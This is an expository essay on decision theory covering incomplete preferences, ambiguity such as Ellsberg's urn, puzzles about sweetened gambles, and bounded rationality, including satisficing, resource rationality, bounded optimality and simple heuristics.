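Benjamin and colleagues trust reconsidered choices because they think such choices are closer to what a person would want if she had thought everything through and made no errors. Many philosophers use a similar idea to explain what is good for someone. Relying on reconsidered choices fits Savage's defence of his axioms particularly well, since he could offer little more than his own reaction on reflection. If his reaction counts as evidence for the axioms, other people's reactions, including Allais's, must count as evidence too.

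But people can also endorse bad rules. Someone may believe, even after careful thought, that a coin that has landed heads five times in a row is due to land tails, and she would still be wrong. Defenders and critics of expected utility can each say that people who disagree with them about independence are making the same kind of mistake. Gilboa acknowledges a related weakness in his standard, which is that someone who keeps to her choices because she never understood the explanation counts as rational.

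Approving a rule in the abstract is even weaker evidence, because people do it before they see where the rule causes trouble. Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to Ben, might well have accepted independence when it was presented as a diagram of coloured circles. When she sees that it forbids the coin toss, she could reasonably decide that the rule was too simple. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler think such conflicts are natural, and that people can sometimes follow the rule and sometimes their judgment about the case without abandoning either.

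Endorsement is more useful for advice. Suppose a woman accepts transitivity but took $15 over a gamble and the gamble over $15.50. If an adviser points this out and she is glad to correct it, he has helped her by her own standards, whether or not the axiom binds anyone else. But if she has heard both Savage's and Allais's arguments and still wants the sure million, the adviser can't appeal to her endorsement of independence. He would need to show her that violating it loses her something she cares about.

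## How can someone choose well with incomplete preferences?

An adviser can't tell the woman choosing between law and the clarinet to maximise her expected utility, because no single utility function describes her preferences. As Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, the standard theory therefore gives her no advice. It needs a complete ranking before it can assign utilities.

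In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that a theory without completeness was possible and wrote that it would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They found this more complicated and less satisfactory, and left it aside. Aumann returned to the problem in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked out the idea in full in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004).

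### One person, several utility functions

Their theorem describes a person by a set of utility functions instead of one. Her preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

If some functions in the set favour L and others favour M, she has no preference between them and isn't indifferent either.

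The usual continuity axiom doesn't suit incomplete preferences, because someone who can't compare some options may find no gamble between the best and worst of three options that is exactly as good as the middle one. Dubra and colleagues instead require preferences to hold in the limit. If one sequence of lotteries approaches L, another approaches M, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in the second, then L must be at least as good as M.

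The traveller can't rank Bangkok against a gamble on Cardiff or Amsterdam when the chance of Cardiff is between 0.5 and 0.8. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, her set of utility functions includes one for every Bangkok utility from 0.5 to 0.8. She can still rank many lotteries. A 0.3 chance of Cardiff and a 0.7 chance of Bangkok has an expected utility of at least 0.65 under every function in the set, so she prefers it to a 0.6 chance of Cardiff and a 0.4 chance of Amsterdam, which always has an expected utility of 0.6.

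Two functions are enough to describe the choice between careers:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 5 |
| Clarinet | 6 | 9 |
| Clarinet with a raise | 7 | 10 |

The raise improves the clarinet career under both functions, so she prefers the career with the raise. But law still scores higher than the better-paid clarinet career under the first function and lower under the second. These are the preferences in the small-improvement argument, and they are consistent with independence and transitivity. Each function has its own scale, so law's 10 in one column can't be compared with the clarinet's 10 in the other.

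The theorem is easiest to understand through changes in probability. Suppose a person thinks that moving ten percentage points of probability from Amsterdam to Bangkok improves one lottery. By independence, the same shift improves every lottery that gives Amsterdam at least a ten percent chance. Her preferences therefore amount to a list of shifts that she counts as improvements. The list also includes larger and smaller versions of each shift and, by transitivity, the combination of any two. In geometry, such a list is called a convex cone.

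A utility function splits the space of possible shifts in half, separating those that lower expected utility from those that don't. A closed convex cone is the overlap of all the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space gives one utility function. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* uses the same geometry to show that if a person's preferences are complete, meaning she accepts either a shift or its reverse in every case, her cone is already a half-space, so one function is enough.

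Different sets of utility functions can describe the same person's preferences. If law scores higher than another job under both functions in the table, it also scores higher under their average, so adding the average to the set changes none of her preferences.

Aumann had looked for a single function that respects the preferences she does have. Adding the two columns gives such a function, which assigns 15 to law, 15 to the clarinet and 17 to the clarinet with a raise. Dubra and colleagues prove that their axioms guarantee one exists. But we can't work out her preferences from it, because it also ranks the better-paid clarinet career above law and ranks the original careers equally.

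### Which options may she choose?

Aumann suggested that the woman may choose any option unless she prefers some particular alternative to it, a rule called *maximality*. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule in 1974, *E-admissibility*, which allows an option only if it is best under at least one function in her set. Both rules exclude the clarinet career without the raise when she could have the raise, and allow either of the other two careers.

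The rules can disagree when there are three or more options. Suppose someone choosing a holiday can't settle how much she cares about adventure and how much about music:

| | Adventure function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain trek | 10 | 0 |
| Opera festival | 0 | 10 |
| Walking tour with a concert | 4 | 4 |

The walking tour is maximal, because the trek is worse under the music function and the festival is worse under the adventure function. It isn't E-admissible, because it isn't best under either function or any weighted average of them. Every such average gives the trek or the festival at least 5, which is more than the tour gets.

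The option of tossing a coin is a good reason to side with Levi here. If she tosses one to decide between the trek and the festival, her expected utility is 5 under both functions, so she prefers the toss to the walking tour. Once the toss is among her options, maximality also rules out the tour.

However, E-admissibility can depend on which utility functions we use to represent her preferences. Suppose the tour scored 6 under both functions. It would still be best under neither, but it would be best under their average, which gives the trek and the festival 5 each. Adding that average to the set doesn't change her preferences, but it makes the rule allow the tour. The rule is more sensible if we always include the weighted averages, because it then allows a compromise worth 6 and rejects one worth 4. Maximality doesn't have this problem because it depends only on her preferences.

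An even more permissive rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, excludes an option only when its highest score is below another option's lowest score. This seems too weak, because the clarinet career can score as high as 9 and the better-paid version as low as 7, so the rule would let the woman refuse the raise for no reason.

### When the odds are unknown

A person can also be unable to rank two bets because she doesn't know the odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins:

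| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins both bets in the second pair and so can't make a difference. These preferences therefore violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

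We can describe such a person by one utility function and a set of probability assignments, one for each number of black balls from 0 to 60. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that she prefers one bet to another only if it has higher expected utility under every assignment. She then has no preference between red and black, since black is the better bet if there are more than 30 black balls and the worse one if there are fewer. For such cases, Bewley added that she keeps what she has unless an alternative has higher expected utility under every assignment. So she won't swap a red ticket for a black one, or vice versa.

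Bewley's theory allows people to choose as they do in Ellsberg's example, but it doesn't explain why so many people who start with no ticket choose the known odds. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a person values each bet by its lowest expected utility. If winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the bets are worth 1/3 and 0 in the first pair and 1/3 and 2/3 in the second, so she prefers red in the first pair and black or yellow in the second.

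The worst-case rule restores completeness by giving every bet a number, but it violates independence. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst case of 0, so she is indifferent between them. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, her chance of winning is 1/3 however many balls are black. She therefore prefers the toss to either bet, but independence requires a mixture of two equally good bets to be just as good as either.

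The rule is also extremely cautious. A bet that pays $1 million on black has a worst case of nothing, so she would rather have a penny. One remedy is to take a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a weight of one quarter on the best case, a bet on black is worth 1/6 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/2. She still makes the usual choices in Ellsberg's example but no longer prefers the penny.

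### Partly complete, partly transitive

Bewley's rule is transitive but not complete. The economists Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the opposite rule, on which one bet is at least as good as another if *at least one* probability assignment supports it. This rule can compare every pair of bets, but it isn't transitive. For example, a bet on red can be at least as good as a bet on black, and the bet on black at least as good as a bet on red with an extra dollar, but the original bet on red is not at least as good as the same bet with an extra dollar.

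Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, examine what lies between these two rules. They imagine a person with several selves, each of which has its own set of probability assignments. The selves could equally be advisers. Suppose a woman who values every dollar equally can bet on rain for a prize of $100. One adviser puts the chance of rain between 30 and 50 per cent, and the other puts it between 45 and 60 per cent. She wants to compare the bet with various sums for certain, and could use either of two tests:

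| | The bet is at least as good as | A sure sum is at least as good as the bet from |
|---|---|---|
| Some adviser agrees on all his estimates | up to $45 | $50 |
| Every adviser agrees on at least one estimate | up to $50 | $45 |

If she accepts a comparison when it passes either test, her preferences are complete, but she must treat every sum from $45 to $50 as just as good as the bet. This rule violates even a weakened form of transitivity that applies only when the first and last options have no unknown odds. It ranks $45 as at least as good as the bet and the bet as at least as good as $50, but $45 is not as good as $50.

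If she requires a comparison to pass both tests, she satisfies the weakened transitivity but can't rank the bet against sums between $45 and $50. To satisfy both conditions, she has to average the results of the two tests and so value the bet at $47.50. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that, in general, these three ways of combining the tests correspond to the axioms. The figure of $47.50 comes from the demand for a complete and consistent ranking, and their proof doesn't make it any better supported by what the advisers know about the weather.

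### The sweetened envelope

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a puzzle about gambles between things a person can't rank. In a version with the two careers, a friend tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes contains the law contract and which contains the clarinet contract. He then adds $10 to the envelope on the right:

| | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Law | Clarinet and $10 |
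| Tails | Clarinet | Law and $10 |

The woman doesn't know how the coin landed, but whichever way it landed, she has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. Bales and colleagues conclude that she may take either, because they think it is always permissible to choose an option whose result, in every possible state of the world, is no worse than the result of any alternative. If she could look inside both envelopes, she would think either choice acceptable, and it seems odd that not looking should oblige her to take the one on the right.

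But the right envelope gives her the same chance of each career as the left, with $10 added. If $10 is worth one point under each of her functions, the right envelope scores 9 and 8, and the left scores 8 and 7. She therefore prefers the right envelope, even though there is no state in which she prefers its contents to those of the left envelope.

Anyone who keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework already accepts this. In their theory a lottery consists only of outcomes and their probabilities, so it makes no difference which career goes with heads. We can therefore swap the careers in the left envelope without changing the lottery, and the right envelope is then better by $10 however the coin lands.

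Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, try to show that the swap makes no difference without assuming it. They start with cases that involve no difficult comparison. Suppose a third job is worse than either career in every way the woman cares about. She should surely be indifferent between getting law on heads and the bad job on tails, and getting them the other way round. The same goes for the clarinet and the bad job. Now take four gambles on three equally likely events:

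| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Law | Clarinet | Bad job |
| Second gamble | Bad job | Clarinet | Law |
| Third gamble | Clarinet | Bad job | Law |
| Fourth gamble | Clarinet | Law | Bad job |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping the bad job with one of the careers, so by the sure-thing principle she is indifferent between the two. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. Both give her the bad job in event 3, so she can ignore that event. The two gambles then differ only in which of the remaining events gives her law and which gives her the clarinet, and she must be indifferent between those arrangements.

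This is a strong argument for someone who accepts the sure-thing principle. Bales and colleagues could reject it, but they would have to explain why the arrangement matters when she can't rank the careers, if it doesn't matter when she can.

The appeal to what she would think if she looked inside is also inconclusive, because she shouldn't always adopt the attitude she would have with full information. Francis and Gustafsson compare two gambles on a coin. One pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays $10 on tails and nothing on heads. She should be indifferent between them now, even though she knows she won't be once she sees the coin.

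The simplest argument for taking the right envelope is that the $10 counts in its favour and nothing counts in favour of the left. Bales and colleagues have a better objection to this argument. In their example, a man has lost all his clothes in a fire, and a charity offers him one of two boxes. Each box has an even chance of containing a voucher for formal clothes and otherwise contains one for casual clothes. Each also has an even chance of containing a suit, and the right box has an extra dollar. In the left box, the suit comes with the casual voucher, a combination he values far above any other, while in the right box it comes with the formal voucher. He should take the left box, although only the dollar would distinguish the boxes if he considered each item separately. This shows that he has to compare whole outcomes. But comparing whole outcomes gives no reason to take the left envelope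 in Hare's puzzle, because each prize is equally likely to be in either envelope and the right one adds $10 whichever prize it holds.

Comparing options state by state also has awkward consequences. Bales and colleagues find it plausible that the woman *must* choose an option that is better in some states and worse in none. Francis and Gustafsson show that this stronger principle leads to cyclic preferences. Take three tickets that each give a one-in-three chance of law, the clarinet and the clarinet with a raise. The prizes can be arranged so that each ticket gives the raise in one state where the next gives the clarinet without it, and she can't rank their prizes in the other two states. She would then have to prefer the first ticket to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

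Hare also developed *deferentialism*, a theory that permits taking the left envelope because it lets a person use a different utility function for each state. Lederman (2023) argues in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that it would also permit someone who loves matchsticks to refuse a coin toss that wins her a hundred of them on heads and loses her one on tails. She could use a function for tails that makes the lost matchstick matter enormously and another for heads that makes the hundred matter little. The right envelope seems much easier to accept than this result.

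### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

Lederman's own puzzle is harder, because rearranging the prizes doesn't solve it. Mira values marbles and matchsticks, and each additional one matters to her as much as the last. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks. She also has no preference between keeping what she has and making the reverse trade. The puzzle is whether she should agree to make one of the two trades, chosen by a coin toss.

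On average, the toss gains her one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. If one utility function counts a marble as 3 and a matchstick as 1, and the other reverses those values, one trade scores −2 under the first function and 10 under the second, while the other trade scores 10 and −2. The toss scores 4 under both, so she prefers it to keeping what she has. But however the coin lands, she will make a trade that she didn't prefer to keeping what she had.

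Lederman finds this preference hard to explain. Mira doesn't enjoy coin tosses for their own sake, and if she doesn't want either prize more than what she has, it is unclear why the toss attracts her. But he shows that she must have this preference if she obeys independence and values gambles on marbles alone, or matchsticks alone, by their averages. He finds none of the possible solutions entirely satisfactory, and considers whether the puzzle is a reason to require complete preferences after all.

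An example from Francis and Gustafsson helps explain the preference. A new employee can choose either a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. She may be unable to rank the first package against either of the others. But the toss gives her $150,000 and 30 days on average, which is less of both than the certain package. If each extra dollar or day is worth the same to her however many she already has, that gives her good reason to prefer the certain package, and she doesn't need an overall ranking of the three packages to see this. Mira can give the same kind of reason for accepting her toss.

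### What it costs to leave gaps

The more utility functions or probability assignments a person's set contains, the less advice she gets from it. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose ways to measure how incomplete her preferences are. For incompleteness due to uncertain beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known probabilities, and measure the width of the range of probabilities at which she can't rank the two. In Ellsberg's urn, that width is 2/3 for a bet on black and 0 for a bet on red. For incompleteness due to uncertain tastes, they compare a lottery with sums of money she would get for certain. If she can't rank an even chance of $100 against any sum between $35 and $45, the measure is $10. To measure both kinds of incompleteness together, they use the range of certain sums that she can't rank against a bet with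 unknown probabilities.

Karni and Vierø show in a simple investment problem that a person with larger gaps in her preferences reacts less to changes in prices and behaves less predictably. Suppose an asset will pay $100 if a company wins a contract, and an investor who follows Bewley's rule puts the chance of that between 40 and 60 per cent. She buys the asset only below $40 and sells it only above $60, so if the price rises from $42 to $58, she does nothing. If she had put the chance between 49 and 51 per cent, she would have bought at $42 and sold at $58.

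Between $40 and $60, her choice depends entirely on whether she already owned the asset. Two investors with the same beliefs and tastes can therefore hold different assets for years because one of them inherited some shares. Neither considers her choice worse than the alternative, but neither can give a reason for the difference. Maximality and E-admissibility don't require her to keep what she has, and also allow her to exchange it, toss a coin or choose in some other way.

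It is also unclear where the set of probabilities comes from. In Ellsberg's urn, the number of black balls limits the possible odds, but for a tennis match between two strangers, a person has to decide which probabilities are too implausible to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to include only those that are reliable enough, but the person must then decide how reliable is enough. Tastes raise a similar problem. The cocoa drinker in Aumann's example was unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would be indifferent. If her preferences have a gap instead, the theorem assumes exact odds at which the gap begins and ends, so she needs two precise numbers instead of one.

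In practice, she can start with the comparisons she is sure of. An adviser can find every utility function that fits them and tell her what follows. If the traveller is sure only that Bangkok is at least as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is between 0.5 and 1. That settles some choices between raffles, and she can stop as soon as the choice she faces is settled. The set of utility functions is then a record of what she has worked out so far, and its edges don't have to mark exact boundaries in her mind.

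### Gaps that could be filled

This suggests a weaker standard than completeness. Gaps in a person's preferences would be rational as long as some complete ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms could fill them without contradicting any of her existing preferences. The woman with the two careers meets this standard, since either of her utility functions would fill her gap. The traveller with cyclic preferences does not, because every complete ranking that satisfies the axioms would contradict at least one of those preferences.

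Even if a person doesn't have or need a complete ranking, there is a reason to care whether a utility function could fit her preferences, because if none could, the fault would lie in the preferences she already has. Suppose she has a finite list of strict preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes. If no utility function fits the list, then some of the shifts in probability that she counts as improvements, taken in the right proportions, cancel out exactly, so she would be approving a series of improvements that together change nothing.

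The standard requires some new preferences. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, every ranking that could complete her preferences puts A above C, so she has no good reason to remain undecided between A and C. The standard also keeps the independence axiom. Someone who takes the sure million in Allais's first pair and the riskier gamble in the second has approved two shifts that cancel out exactly, so the standard rules out her choices, just as the original theory does. Anyone who thinks those choices are reasonable will find the standard too strict.

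Under the axioms of Dubra and colleagues, a ranking that fills the gaps always exists. When the odds are unknown, the ranking has to fit a single set of probabilities as well as a single utility function. Nau gives axioms under which at least one such pair exists, but also describes an example by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane in which none does. The preferences in that example lie strictly between those of two people who maximise expected utility. One thinks the first of two states has a probability of 0.1 and gives a certain prize a utility of 0.1, and the other uses 0.3 and 0.4. If we average their valuations equally, the same prize has a utility of about 0.33 in the first state and 0.23 in the second. The preferences satisfy a reasonable list of axioms, but a person could complete them only by valuing the same prize differently in different states.

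### A wider theory or a different one?

Mathematically, using a set of utility functions generalises expected utility theory. If the set contains one function, or several that differ only in scale and zero point, the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and a person following either rule of choice maximises expected utility. If the functions differ in other ways, she still has to accept every comparison on which they all agree. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, by contrast, is a rival to expected utility theory, because it keeps the complete ranking but changes how a person values gambles.

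As an ideal for people, the wider theory is more of a departure from von Neumann–Morgenstern theory. It requires a person to avoid options that her own values count against, and it often leaves several others open without implying that one of them is the best and she has failed to find it. The difference is hard to see in any single choice, because if she follows E-admissibility, some perfect maximiser would have made the same choice.

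It appears when we put several choices together. Suppose the woman takes law today when she could have had the clarinet career with a raise. Next year she chooses again and takes the clarinet career without a raise when she could have had law. Each choice is best under one of her functions, but no single utility function fits both, since she prefers the raise to no raise. She can avoid losses of this kind by taking account of what she has already turned down. Bradley also argues in *Pick the sugar* that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. But if the second choice was a new one and the raise was no longer available, it is hard to say what she did wrong. An observer who compared her choices with a single utility function would still have to count at least one of them as a mistake.

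## What standard suits a person with limited time and computing power?

A person with several utility functions has more freedom than a person with one, but to apply E-admissibility she has to score her options under every function in her set. Von Neumann–Morgenstern theory requires only one score per option, and even that is often more than anyone can work out.

It is hard to rank lotteries by eye in a way that satisfies the theory's axioms. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, notes that the person the theory describes never has to multiply a utility by a probability; she ranks the lotteries available to her and takes the top one. But the traveller could hardly see at a glance that the Bangkok-heavy raffle beat the Cardiff-heavy one by 0.66 to 0.64, and unless she calculates, she will get such comparisons right only by luck.

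To comply fully with the axioms, a person must also have consistent preferences over every possible lottery, not just the options she faces, and even two outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries. If her preferences are consistent, she needs only one number for each outcome, but she has to find those numbers and use them without error. In Savage's version, the cook with one doubtful egg has to rank 36 assignments of consequences to states. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion assignments to rank.

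In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, listed what such a theory requires. A person must know what each option could lead to, attach a value and a probability to every outcome, and rank the values in one consistent order. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or can, when a choice is at all complex. He also noted that the theory has no room for "unanticipated consequences".

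Simon estimated that, in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can go about 10²⁴ ways. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 30 million years. Chess is much better defined than choosing a career, because it has fixed rules, no hidden information and only three possible results.

### Small worlds and large ones

Savage summed up his ideal in the proverb "Look before you leap", but he thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life at once. His compromise with the opposite proverb, that you can cross that bridge when you come to it, was to apply the ideal only within a *small world*, a simplified problem with a manageable list of states and consequences.

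A raffle and the omelette problem are small worlds, unlike large worlds, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes in advance. For example, a woman who moves abroad at twenty can't assign a utility to the trade she will take up there if she has never heard of it.

Most small worlds are simplified descriptions of a larger one. In one of Savage's examples, a man is deciding whether to buy a sedan, a convertible or neither. Each option is a gamble on repairs, the weather and much else, but he would naturally treat it as if he knew how much he would enjoy it. If he values the convertible at 10 and the sedan at 8, he should buy the convertible, as long as the 10 allows for a wet climate. If it doesn't, he can follow the axioms perfectly and still buy the wrong car. He can check only by thinking about a somewhat larger world, and then he has to ask whether that one also leaves out something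 that matters.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon proposed a procedure, which he later named *satisficing*, that needs much less knowledge. A person first sets an *aspiration level*, the least she would find satisfactory. She then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it.

In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards any offer of $15,000 or more as acceptable. One objection is that this standard treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so she may never have to choose between $16,000 and $25,000.

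A chess player can use the same approach by looking for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, and then checking how the opponent could reply. In two positions that Simon tried, this left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine.

The aspiration level has to be adjustable, because a seller who insists on $30,000 may never sell. Simon (1953), in an earlier draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, suggested that the level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she has trouble finding them. She can also widen her search when she fails to find one, and Simon expected persistent people to do this more.

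Satisficing doesn't require a complete ranking. Simon described a person who compares jobs by salary, climate and the pleasantness of the work, with no common unit for them. That person can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all. The woman choosing between law and the clarinet could do the same. Law scored 8 for security and 4 for enjoyment, and the clarinet career scored 4 and 8. If she requires at least 4 for security and 6 for enjoyment, only the clarinet career qualifies, and she can choose it without deciding how much security a unit of enjoyment is worth.

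But she has to set the minimums, and a different pair would have selected law. If she requires only 4 for each, both careers qualify and she takes whichever she considers first. The procedure also goes wrong if she applies it mechanically to options already in front of her. Offered the clarinet career with and without a raise, she might accept the version without the raise because it was the first to qualify, although comparing the two would take almost no time.

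### Maximising with search costs

Stopping early can also be a way of maximising. The economist George Stigler showed in 1961 how a buyer could weigh the time spent collecting prices against the money she would save. A seller can set her acceptance price by the same reasoning.

Suppose offers for the house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $13,000 and $17,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $500. If she has an offer of $15,000, the next has an even chance of being better, by $1,000 on average. Waiting therefore gains her $500 on average, which is exactly what it costs. She should refuse anything below $15,000 and accept anything above it. Other acceptance prices do worse:

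| Acceptance price | Average sale price | Average number of offers | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | $15,500 | 1.33 | $14,833 |
| $15,000 | $16,000 | 2 | $15,000 |
| $16,000 | $16,500 | 4 | $14,500 |
| $16,500 | $16,750 | 8 | $12,750 |

A buyer who saw her accept $15,200 couldn't tell whether she was maximising or satisficing, but maximising requires her to know more. To calculate the best acceptance price, she needs the range of offers, their probabilities and the cost of waiting. To satisfice, she can start at $16,500 and lower her price after a few disappointing weeks, without estimating any of these. Simon thought one advantage of his procedure was that nobody has to work out the cost of getting more information.

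Starting at $16,500 is simpler, but it may delay her by several weeks. Whether the simplicity is worth the delay depends on how hard the calculation would have been.

### Counting the cost of thinking

The psychologist Falk Lieder (2020) defines rationality in a way that includes this cost. On his definition, people are rational if they reason and decide with strategies that make the best use of their limited time and mental resources. He calls this *resource rationality*. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give it a formula. For a single decision, the best procedure h is the one with the highest value of

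E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of using h],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The cost includes the other uses a person could have made of the same time and attention. She can choose only among procedures that a human brain can carry out.

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and can either compare all 20 on the market or stop at the first good one. She measures the flats and her lost weekends on the same scale:

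| | Average value of the flat | Cost of finding it | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all 20 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Stop at a good one | 80 | 10 | 70 |

If only the quality of the flat mattered, she should compare all 20. Given the cost of viewing, she does better to stop early, even though she will usually get a worse flat. If she could view flats online at half the cost, stopping early and comparing all 20 would both have a net value of 75, and at any lower cost she should compare them all.

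Stigler's buyer also considers the time and money it takes to visit shops. Lieder and Griffiths add the effort of thinking about what she finds there. Imagining every situation in which she might use a product takes more effort than comparing two price tags, and that effort can be decisive even when getting all the information takes no time or money.

Satisficing is sometimes the best procedure by this standard. Lieder and Griffiths report a proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is optimal in certain problems where gathering information takes time or effort.

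### What happens to expected utility

This approach still uses expected utility, but to rank procedures instead of individual choices, and a good procedure can produce choices that violate the axioms. Suppose the woman accepts the first flat she sees that is worth at least 80, and the market includes one worth 82 and another worth 88. She takes whichever of the two she sees first. An observer who assumed that she had considered both would conclude that her preferences had changed. But she always prefers the flat worth 88, and her procedure serves her well on average.

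Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by Matějka and McKay in which people use their limited attention as well as possible. In this model, adding an option can make a person more likely to choose one that was already available. A perfect maximiser who already knew the value of every option would never do this, because a new option doesn't change which of the old ones is best.

The formula assumes the expected utility rule, so it isn't a new argument for it. Suppose stopping early is equally likely to leave the woman with a net value of 100 or 40, while comparing all 20 flats is certain to give her 60. By expected utility she should stop early, since that averages 70. But if she weighs risks as Buchak allows, with r(p) = p², stopping early is worth only 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55, so she should compare them all. A critic of independence can therefore accept that thinking uses up time and effort and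 still reject the formula.

To use the formula, the woman also has to put flats and weekends on one scale, but she doesn't need an exact exchange rate. In the example, stopping early is better as long as she values her lost time at more than half of what the table assumes. So someone with large gaps in her preferences may still be able to rank two ways of deciding.

Lieder and Griffiths describe the idea as a method for building models of the mind, not a fully worked-out standard for assessing human judgement. Their method is to assume certain mental limits, derive the best procedure under them, compare it with how people behave, and revise the assumptions if the two differ. This is a sensible way to study the mind but a poor test of rationality, because nobody can fail it if the researcher may keep revising the assumed limits until the behaviour comes out as the best possible. The researcher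 needs independent evidence for those limits, just as for including regret in the description of an outcome.

When researchers do measure the costs separately, people sometimes fall short. In some experiments, subjects earn points for correctly judging whether more dots are moving left or right, and can maximise their earnings by trading accuracy against speed. Lieder and Griffiths report that subjects in this task collect too much evidence before they answer, so they earn less than they would by answering sooner.

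### Deciding how to decide

The woman looking for a flat still has to work out that stopping early is the better procedure. Suppose the effort of doing so lowers her result by 15. She then ends up with 70 − 15 = 55, less than the 60 she would have got by comparing every flat without thinking about procedures. She could first consider whether working this out is worth the effort, but that takes thought too, as does deciding whether to consider it, and so on without end.

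Computer scientists ran into this regress when they tried to design artificial agents. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes several ideals. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Since calculation takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial settings. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started calculating. A calculatively rational chess program picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

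The statistician I. J. Good suggested maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian interpret this as choosing the best combination of thought and action for each decision. They object that choosing the best way to think is often harder than solving the original problem, and also takes time.

Their own standard is *bounded optimality*, from which Lieder and Griffiths developed resource rationality. Bounded optimality applies to a whole program rather than to single actions or trains of thought. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same surroundings. The regress stops because the program only has to be the best, not prove that it is. Since a machine can run only a finite number of programs, at least one of them meets the standard.

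Russell and Subramanian think satisficing does not meet this standard as general advice. Researchers have calculated the best aspiration level for some problems, but a person who only adjusts the level never asks whether a different procedure would work better.

Lieder and Griffiths propose that, in people, most of the search for good procedures has already happened through evolution, childhood development and learning. The woman doesn't have to solve the formula, because she has simple rules and habits that have worked before. They accept that this process is imperfect, and that people may also need rules of thumb for choosing which rules to use.

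Evolution and learning can give someone habits that let her decide well without an endless calculation, but she has less reason to trust those habits than it may seem. Evolution favours procedures that helped her ancestors have descendants, and she may want other things. Learning works best when she makes the same kind of choice often and soon finds out how it went, so it helps her more with buying groceries than with choosing a career, which she will do only once or twice.

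The computer scientist Sanmay Das raises two further difficulties. A program is bounded-optimal only for a certain mix of problems, and it isn't obvious which mix to expect. Even when we know the mix, finding the best program is usually too hard. So a person who aims at this standard knows that some procedure meets it but can't check whether hers does.

She can still use the standard to compare the few procedures she has thought of, and to judge when comparing them is most likely to be worthwhile. If she expects to look for a flat ten times in her life, the 15 she spends on comparing procedures comes to 1.5 per search. She then nets 68.5 per search, more than she would get by viewing every flat.

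### Rules that suit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a decision rule *ecologically rational* if it succeeds in the environment where people use it, whether or not the resulting choices are consistent with each other. Lieder and Griffiths trace the idea to Simon, who thought a good strategy must fit both the mind and its surroundings. The rules Gigerenzer's group studies usually ignore most of the available information.

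Ignoring information can save effort, but it can also make a decision more accurate. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this in 1999 on 20 sets of real data, on subjects that included house prices and school drop-out rates. The task was to decide which of two cases scored higher, for example which of two schools had the higher drop-out rate. A rule called "take the best" uses the most reliable clue that distinguishes the two cases and ignores all the others. The researchers compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together:

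| | Take the best | Multiple regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of clues used | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Correct on the cases used to set up the method | 75% | 77% |
| Correct on new cases | 71% | 68% |

Regression did better than the simple rule on the cases the researchers used to calculate the regression weights, but worse on new ones. When there are few cases, some of those weights reflect chance patterns in the data. The simple rule is less likely to pick up such patterns.

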